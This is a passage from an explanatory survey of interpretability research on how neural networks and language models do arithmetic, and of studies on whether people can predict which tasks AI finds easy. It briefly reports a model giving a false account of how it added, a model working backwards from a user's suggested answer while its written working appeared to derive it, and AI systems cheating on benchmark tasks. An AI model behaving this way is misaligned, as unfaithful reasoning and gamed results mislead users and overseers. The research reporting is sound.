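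The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the network still did poorly on new sums until about 9,400. For most of that time, its answers didn't show that it was learning a general method. Training penalized large weights, and the circles needed less weight than the memorized sums, so the network gradually lost the memorized sums and kept the circles.

### Taking the network apart

A pattern of circles in the weights could be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing parts of the network. Its main layer has 512 neurons, each of which outputs a single number. They replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with the formulas their explanation predicted. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss, a finer measure of error, rose by only 3%.

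They then removed parts of the network's output. Without the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five circles, the network did no better than chance. When they kept those frequencies and removed nearly everything else, the loss fell by 70%. If the network had relied on another method, the second removal should have ruined its performance.

This is unusually strong evidence about what a network does, but getting it took a lot of manual work on a one-layer network trained on one simple task.

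### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that very similar networks can learn a different method for the same task. The paper called the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both first place the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, just inside the rim. The point halfway between 1 and 2 lies opposite, at 45 degrees. On the clock, both pairs add up to 3, and so do 12 and 3, 11 and 4, and 9 and 6. The halfway points of all these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can find the answer by computing which line is closest to the halfway point.

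The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 numbers, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. When they left a Pizza network with only one of its six circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With all six it got every sum right, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

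The method a network learned seemed to depend on its attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each position in the text draws on the others. Attention lets a network multiply its inputs together, which the Clock method requires and the Pizza method does not. Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention and saw networks switch fairly sharply from one method to the other.

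Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks met their strict test for arranging numbers in a circle, and between 6% and 12% of their deeper networks did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers didn't work out how those networks added. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and lists their study among those that found it.

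Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of a procedure related to a theorem about remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A program can therefore find a sum by working out a few of its remainders separately and looking for the number that fits them all. The networks use a looser version, in which each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that the groups have in common.

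In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled a Clock and the other a Pizza. They looked at all the neurons belonging to one circle together, rather than one at a time, and found the Pizza's filled disc in both networks. They then trained hundreds more networks and could hardly tell the two kinds apart. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

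Their argument concerns the middle of the calculation, where the two numbers are combined. It does not dispute the circles, the final scores, or most of what Nanda and colleagues tested. But these researchers could read every weight of a tiny network that does one kind of sum, and after more than two years they still disagreed about whether two such networks use the same method. Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a method. Two clerks who both sort files alphabetically may pick up each file differently, and someone has to decide whether that makes their methods different.

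Earlier studies found a dense jumble of frequencies in networks that do multiplication on a clock, and took this as a sign of a less understandable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the jumble came from using a mathematical tool designed for addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, the pattern is simple and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

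On a clock with seven numbers, for example, counting starts again after every 7, so the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, which are two and three, and read off the fifth number, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, and subtracting 7 also leaves 5. People used the same principle for centuries to multiply with tables of logarithms, so humans can think of this method, though hardly anyone would for such a small calculation.

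### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The networks described so far did only clock arithmetic, in which sums start again at a number such as 12 or 113. A language model has to handle ordinary sums, and it learns to add as a small part of learning to predict text. Most people would probably guess that it uses the method they learned at school, which is to add the last digits, carry the one, and add the tens.

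Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

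Both halves of this method are familiar to people, who estimate restaurant bills and have mostly memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But few would do both at once and combine the results. The tracing also showed no sign that the network carried the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can get the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers swapped this part for the one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Somebody reading the model's output would see only a correct date and probably assume the model had memorized it.

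In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found clock faces in three other language models, each with between six and eight billion weights. These models represent a number by its position on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles, which start again after 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle of 10 gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral like a spring. They argue that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum.

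To test this, they gave the model one sum and then replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for another number. If the model relied on the helix, a state calculated from the helix formula should work nearly as well as the real one. At the best point in the network, the calculated state shifted the output towards the new answer about 86% as much as the real one did. A state calculated from a smooth curve with the same number of adjustable terms shifted it only 37% as much.

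*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports that models estimate the size of a sum separately from working out properties such as whether it is odd or even. Studies of several models, using different techniques, have therefore found that models combine a rough size with exact remainders. Researchers agree less about how these parts fit together. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results suggest that the helix leaves something out, since it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the model's state when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

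Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* examines how Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, finds the month six months after August. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same circles as for ordinary sums, and none of them has twelve positions like a clock face, even though the months repeat after 12. A person would more likely count through the months or picture them in a ring.

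When the company also changed the internal sum, the predicted month changed with it. But this required making the signals many times stronger than they normally are, so the company describes its account as "compelling, but incomplete".

These methods also lead to mistakes that the school method wouldn't cause. A language model writes an answer from left to right, so it needs to know about a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), models work out the carry by looking just one digit ahead. That usually works for adding two numbers but often fails for several, because the carries get more complicated.

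Looking one column ahead can also fail with two numbers. In 77778 + 22222, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the last column and passes through four columns that each add up to 9. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so looking at the next column alone isn't enough. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a small network, trained only on five-digit addition, that failed on exactly this sum. A child working from right to left would find it no harder than any other sum with five carries.

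### The model says it carried the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. The model did add 6 and 9 separately, but the rest of its reply describes the method taught in school rather than those two paths.

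The researchers explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong, as the stocking shoppers showed, but the model's error is in a way more misleading, because its explanation is what listeners would expect if they pictured a person doing the sum.

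In another example, a user suggested an answer to a problem before the model wrote out its working. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, but the written working looked like a calculation leading to the answer.

Models can sometimes report something about their internal states. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey published an experiment in which he added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. It couldn't have got the answer from reading about other people's thoughts, since the added pattern appeared nowhere in the conversation. But it failed in most trials, and naming a concept is much simpler than describing how it does addition.

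In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to simple hypothetical requests. Each model did this better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, but the advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. A model can predict its answer without being able to describe how it produces that answer, so this result is compatible with the false story about carrying.

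### When the human guess is right

Sometimes a person who imagined doing the task would have guessed better than the experts. Language models produce text one word at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming couplets by improvising, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". (A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that a researcher can match to an idea.)

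When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Anyone who has tried to write a couplet would think of choosing the rhyme first. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised the others or their tools failed to detect a plan.

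The model also found the capital of the state containing Dallas partly as a person might, by identifying Texas first and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento. A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

The chess program AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it is a stricter test of whether networks pick up human ideas than these models, which learned from human writing. In a 2021 study of its network, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, listed many ideas that people and conventional chess programs use, such as which side has more material, whether a king is safe, and whether a player can capture the queen. They then checked whether a simple formula could calculate each one from the network's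 internal activity.

It could for many of these ideas, and more accurately as training went on. Nanda and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. The relative values AlphaZero placed on the pieces also moved close to the conventional ones Shannon used in his formula.

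A formula can detect information that a network contains but doesn't use. McGrath and colleagues also found that AlphaZero developed its ideas differently from people. In recorded games from the last few centuries, players at first strongly preferred to open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and only later took up a wider range of openings. AlphaZero began with no preference and then narrowed its choices. The researchers could search only for ideas that already had names, so the overlap with human chess may be smaller than it looks. Later work looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't yet have.

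The rules of chess probably explain much of the overlap. A queen can go to more squares than a rook, whoever is playing, and a player who ignores this will usually lose. When a task favours an idea this strongly, people can predict that a good network will have something like it, even if the network uses it in a calculation that no person could follow.

### Do different networks end up alike?

If the structure of the world makes some ideas more useful than others, separately trained networks should come to resemble one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is happening. They took pictures with captions and compared which pictures an image network treated as similar with which captions a language model treated as similar. The more capable the language model, the more closely its similarities matched the image network's, even though it had been trained without pictures.

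"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that networks trained on images and networks trained on text are converging on a shared picture of reality, because the same world produces both. But the best match scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The paper says it isn't clear whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or poor agreement.

Networks use more similar methods for modular addition, a far simpler task that works like adding hours on a clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image-generating network that learned to do these sums with pictures in place of numerals. Like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, it used repeating patterns and the trigonometry of adding angles, even though the two networks have quite different designs.

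So someone who had studied one of these networks would have a good chance of guessing how the next one adds. Imagining how a person would add would have helped little with either. Evidence that networks converge supports guesses based on how people think only where people have arrived at the same ideas, because networks can become more like one another without becoming more like people.

### How much of the method can researchers see?

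Researchers can usually describe only part of a large model's calculation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples they chose to present are successes, so they are good evidence that a model can add by two paths or plan a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does.

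The technique is also indirect. The researchers built a substitute for part of the model, with up to 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. They traced the calculation through the substitute and tested their findings by changing the real model. But the substitute doesn't explain attention, which it takes from the original model. In an example about opposites, the tracing couldn't follow a crucial step in getting from "small" to "large" because that step depended on attention.

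Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model when it came out, and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones. A larger model might add in the same way, or it might have learned a better method. Newer models also often write out long reasoning before they answer, so part of their method is in that text.

Two teams can reach different conclusions about which method a network uses, even when the network is small. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained to combine rearrangements of a list used a generalized version of the clock method. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later trained networks under the same conditions and concluded that they instead sort the rearrangements into overlapping groups. Both teams had tested their explanations on the networks. An explanation can pass such tests because it correctly describes part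 of the method, or because it describes a by-product that usually changes along with the method.

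## Can people tell which tasks an AI system will find easy?

People who use an AI system seldom need to know how it works, but they do need some idea of which tasks it will get right. The obvious way to guess is by how hard each task is for a person, though AI researchers noticed decades ago that such guesses can be wrong. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how often they are wrong and how heavily people rely on them.

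### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. For a chess robot, for example, choosing moves that beat a grandmaster turned out to be easier than picking up the pieces.

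Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at both that they don't notice the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought it seems difficult only because people haven't yet become good at it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) revises part of this explanation. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, points out that a skill's age alone can't explain the pattern, because communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. For the explanation to hold, a skill must also have greatly affected an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Good eyesight did, but an animal gained little from communicating well if the rest of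 its species communicated badly.

Erdil also argues that genes can't specify the strength of each connection in the brain, because the human genome has about three billion base pairs, the units of its code, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Genes can only shape the brain's layout and the way it learns, and each person then does the learning within a lifetime. If evolution greatly refined how people learn to see and move, they can learn these things from relatively little experience. AI systems make up for weaker learning methods with far more data, so Erdil expects them to catch up first on tasks where evolution did little to improve human learning and data are plentiful. Language meets both conditions, which would explain why fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots.

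Erdil also suggests that Moravec's paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a skill is by how much people differ at it. Almost everyone can cross a cluttered room and few can play chess well, so chess looks harder. But if evolution has refined a skill in everybody, people will hardly differ at it, however complicated it is. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the wider the gap between an average person and the best people with the same training, the sooner AI systems are likely to take over the task. He predicted early automation for the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and music, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

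Erdil calls this picture speculative. AI systems have since made fast progress in mathematics and programming, as he expected. But programs can check many of the answers in both fields, which gives a model almost unlimited practice. Someone could therefore have made the same prediction without thinking about evolution.

### Which tasks count?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In the January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he objects that nobody has tested it. A test would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. He suspects researchers have looked only at the tasks that interest them.

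Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve these every day, and researchers rarely write papers about them. Many others, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and most researchers leave them alone. That leaves tasks such as football, which is hard only for robots, and searching the web, which is hard only for people.

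To see how much this could matter, suppose there were 400 tasks, 100 in each of Narayanan's four groups. Half of the tasks people find easy would be easy for AI, as would half of the tasks people find hard, so human difficulty would not help predict AI difficulty. Suppose also that researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and AI differ, but only 10 from each of the two groups on which they agree. Of the 110 discussed tasks that people find easy, 100 would be hard for AI, which would make the paradox look like a general rule.

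Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He thinks abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities, since reasoning about everyday matters takes common sense, which Moravec's followers consider hard for AI. He notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, neural networks suddenly became much better at recognizing objects, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

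His argument shows that the evidence for the paradox is weak. He also says that the paradox has no predictive power, but that doesn't follow, because a pattern that nobody has properly tested may still exist. It is also unclear what a fair sample of all possible tasks would contain, so the dispute may never be settled in that form. Erdil thinks that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are related, but that the history of natural selection hides the connection.

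Some difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is solving it. In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms, and there is one 6-kilogram item worth £66 and two 5-kilogram items worth £50 each. The 6-kilogram item has the highest value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which fit together and are worth £100 in total. With more items, a person or a program may have to compare a great many combinations to be sure of finding the best one.

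Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave 20 people eight knapsack problems that varied in how hard they were for a computer. According to the University of Melbourne's *Computer 'brains' solving mysteries of human behaviour*, people did much better than chance, but the problems that were hard for a computer were also hard for them. They also worked harder on those problems, which suggested to Murawski that they could somehow sense the difficulty. The experiment was small and tested only one kind of puzzle. A computer can also get through vastly more combinations than a person, so it may be able to solve problems that are hard for both but beyond a person's reach. Narayanan says such problems will probably always be hard for AI, yet programs found the best route through 85,900 points on a microchip, which no person could have done by hand.

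### The human generalization function

People usually ask a chatbot a few questions, see how it does, and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this guess the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question and the model's answer, and its output is how strongly a person believes the model will get another question right.

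An example from mathematics shows why it matters whether people can predict which tasks a model will get right. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The calculus model gets right every question that the arithmetic model does, so it will score at least as high on any fixed test. But a user who tries out the arithmetic model will soon use it only for arithmetic, while a user who sees the other model do advanced calculus will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If each user asks 100 questions of every kind they trust their model to answer, the arithmetic model gets 100 out of 100 right and the calculus model gets 200 out of 300. The calculus model gives more right answers, but also 100 wrong ones that its user didn't expect. Whether that makes it worse depends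 on how much harm a mistake does.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The researchers never named the model. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two widely used tests of language models, on subjects from law to tracking objects as people swap them.

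For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, learns nothing about how well it does arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. They repeated this over seven stages and collected 18,972 examples.

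People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4, given ten examples, was correct 64% of the time. BERT also predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

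Vafa and colleagues then tested how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight real models. The score for each question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 70% sure scores 0.7 if the answer is right, and 0.3α if it is wrong. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses α points, it is worth using the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 1 therefore suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who insists on being 99% sure. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that results lie between 0 and 1.

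| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. An accurate model does well at the 50% threshold because people tend to expect right answers, so GPT-4's good score doesn't show that people knew which questions it would get right. Even if people gave every question the same 62% chance of being answered correctly, a model that answered 80% of questions correctly would score 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38, or about 0.57, while one that answered 40% correctly would score about 0.48.

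At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and it is close to people's average doubt that the model will answer those questions correctly. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident that it would correctly answer questions it got wrong. Because GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, people see it succeed more often, which raises their confidence even on questions it will get wrong.

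The effect is real in principle but tiny in these figures. At the 99% threshold, the small model Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, only 0.013 higher than GPT-4. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, so the gap may be partly due to chance. At the 90% threshold, GPT-4 still scored best. There is stronger evidence that people were far too confident about the wrong answers of every model tested.

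### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

In the calculus example, the user assumes that a model that can do the harder subject can also do the easier one. This assumption works quite well for students. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI the same way. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured the difficulty of each by how many people got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and the average person 67%. Whether ChatGPT answered a problem correctly had no relation to how hard people found it.

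Participants earned money for correctly predicting whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. They expected both to do worse on harder problems, but predicted a drop only about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and were more impressed when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. These reactions were mistaken for this model and these problems, though they would be sensible when judging a student's answers.

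Even after repeated feedback, some people still misjudge which problems to give an AI system. In one experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI system, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the system, for an average success rate of 72%. When the system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up giving the system every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and only 15% gave the system everything. A human-like appearance seems to encourage people to expect that an AI system will find the same problems easy as humans do.

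Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that advises parents. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, but it sometimes misunderstood a question and gave a useless answer. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to put the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. A person could more easily make the first mistake than the second. Among parents who saw the less humanlike kind of error, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike kind.

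*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, and keep expecting it after seeing evidence against it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how this happens as people move between tasks. Its 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with the help of what looked like a single AI system. The researchers had scripted the system's answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the system began the next task 3 to 4 points more confident.

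Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that does one thing well is often good at others. The other main error they found is harder to excuse. Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. For example, if the system's record warranted a drop in confidence from 80% to 60%, they would have stopped at about 70%.

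None of these experiments followed people who had used a recent model for months, so they don't show how much experience helps. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had experience and still misjudged whether AI saved them time, but nobody asked them to predict which tasks it would get right. Knowledge of the subject may help more than experience with the model. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of scientific experiments, and also collected ratings from human experts. The models were more accurate on experiments that the experts had rated less difficult and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence were a poor guide to their accuracy.

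### Where the mistakes fall

GPT-3.5's results on school mathematics may not be typical. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of several families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions with human judgements of how difficult the questions were. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, still made some mistakes on very easy questions, so users needed to check even those answers. These models also declined to answer less often than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed.

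Later studies mostly agree that the same questions tend to be hard for people and models, at least within one kind of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that involve choosing the likelier explanation of some events. When at least three quarters of the models got a problem right, 84.6% of people did too. When at least three quarters of the models got it wrong, so did about half the people. The correlation between people's success and the models' success was 0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation from one problem to another unexplained.

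As models become more capable, the tasks they find hard don't consistently become more or less like the ones people find hard. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that larger models generally agreed more closely with people about which sentence structures are hard. The biggest disagreement was over sentences that lead readers to a wrong first reading, such as "The old man the boat", which models had more trouble with than other structures. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' results with nationwide error rates on a Korean exam. Letting a model reason for longer changed both how many questions it got right and which ones. Model families varied in how closely their failures matched the questions people found hard.

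Two studies of word puzzles show errors in opposite directions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to find words that met certain spelling conditions. They missed "data", "papa" and "toon" more than 92% of the time, though people found these words easy. The models must have learned such common words, so a likely reason is that language models process text in chunks that are often whole words, which gives them less direct access to the letters than a person looking at the page has. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, which suggests that the models had the same weaknesses.

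*The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each tried by three people. Most models did better on puzzles that more of the people had solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed, so anyone who expected it to fail where people did would have been wrong about most of those puzzles. The researchers went through them by hand and found no single cause.

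These results are compatible with Moravec's claim because he compared very different kinds of task, such as draughts and walking, while most of these studies compare questions of the same kind. A person may therefore be fairly good at guessing which of two logic problems will be harder for a model, but much worse at guessing whether a logic problem will be harder for it than a spelling problem.

### Tasks measured in human hours

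METR, which ran the trial with software developers, uses human working time to compare AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

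To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (T/H)ᵏ),

where T is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When T equals H, the formula gives one half. Suppose a system completes half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute ones, which is roughly what METR reported for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Then k is about 1, and the curve predicts success on 91% of six-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 6% of sixteen-hour tasks.

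With a curve this steep, human time is a useful guide to what a system can do. But the curve describes an average, so a system may always succeed at one task that takes a person an hour and always fail at another. METR's tasks also mostly have clear goals and results that a program can check, unlike much professional work. In May 2026 METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had, and the best systems had already reached about that level. Systems that cheat on the tasks can also distort the estimate.

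The steepness may not apply to other kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 kinds of written task from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. Forty-one language models attempted examples of these tasks, and workers with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept the results without changes. The workers judged that 60% of the results would be accepted.

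Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Compared with tasks that had a 60% success rate, tasks that took ten times as long had a rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. In the formula above, k is about 0.12 instead of 1. In about half of the groups of jobs, there was no statistically significant relation between length and success.

The steepness of the curve also affects how much a doubling of the horizon raises the success rate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But on such a flat curve, a doubling raises a 60% success rate by only about two percentage points. On the steeper curve, it would raise a 50% success rate to 67%, so two people who hear the same doubling time could picture very different progress.

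The flat curve may partly reflect the study's methods. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which would have excluded many tasks that are hard for AI. Workers estimated how long the tasks take, and errors in those estimates tend to flatten a curve. Workers also judged written answers by reading them, which makes mistakes in long answers easier to miss than they would be with automated tests.

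### Easy jobs on a computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out a job through a series of actions, on 108 jobs that involve using a computer. One job was to file an expenses claim by finding receipts in emails, checking them against bank records and filling in an awkward web form. The researchers measured how hard a job was for humans by the time a skilled person would need. They called a job hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average.

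| Time for a skilled person | Share of jobs that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Long jobs were hard for agents more often than short ones, as METR's approach would suggest. But only 11.1% of the short jobs were easy for agents, meaning that they earned more than 70% of the credit. Someone who assumed that agents could do whatever a person can do in under half an hour would usually have been wrong.

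Some of the short tasks depended on seeing and reacting quickly. On one booking site, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. The agent receives a still picture of the screen, works out where the button is and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. People find this easy because they watch the screen continuously, hardly noticing that they do, which makes it a small modern example of Moravec's paradox.

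The researchers conclude that trends in time horizons apply only partly to computer use in general. But their results give some support to the view that agents do worse on jobs that take people longer. When they counted only jobs that an agent completed in full, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. A job can also take a long time without being difficult, such as spending an afternoon copying 500 addresses into a form.

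The 44.4% figure also needs some care, because it may rest on as few as nine jobs, the smallest number that would produce the published percentages. The researchers also designed the test to be hard for existing agents. On the earlier version of OSWorld, where a typical job takes a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 had already reached 83.5%. Of all the computer tasks that take people under half an hour, agents would probably find a much larger share easy.

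### How quickly the answer changes

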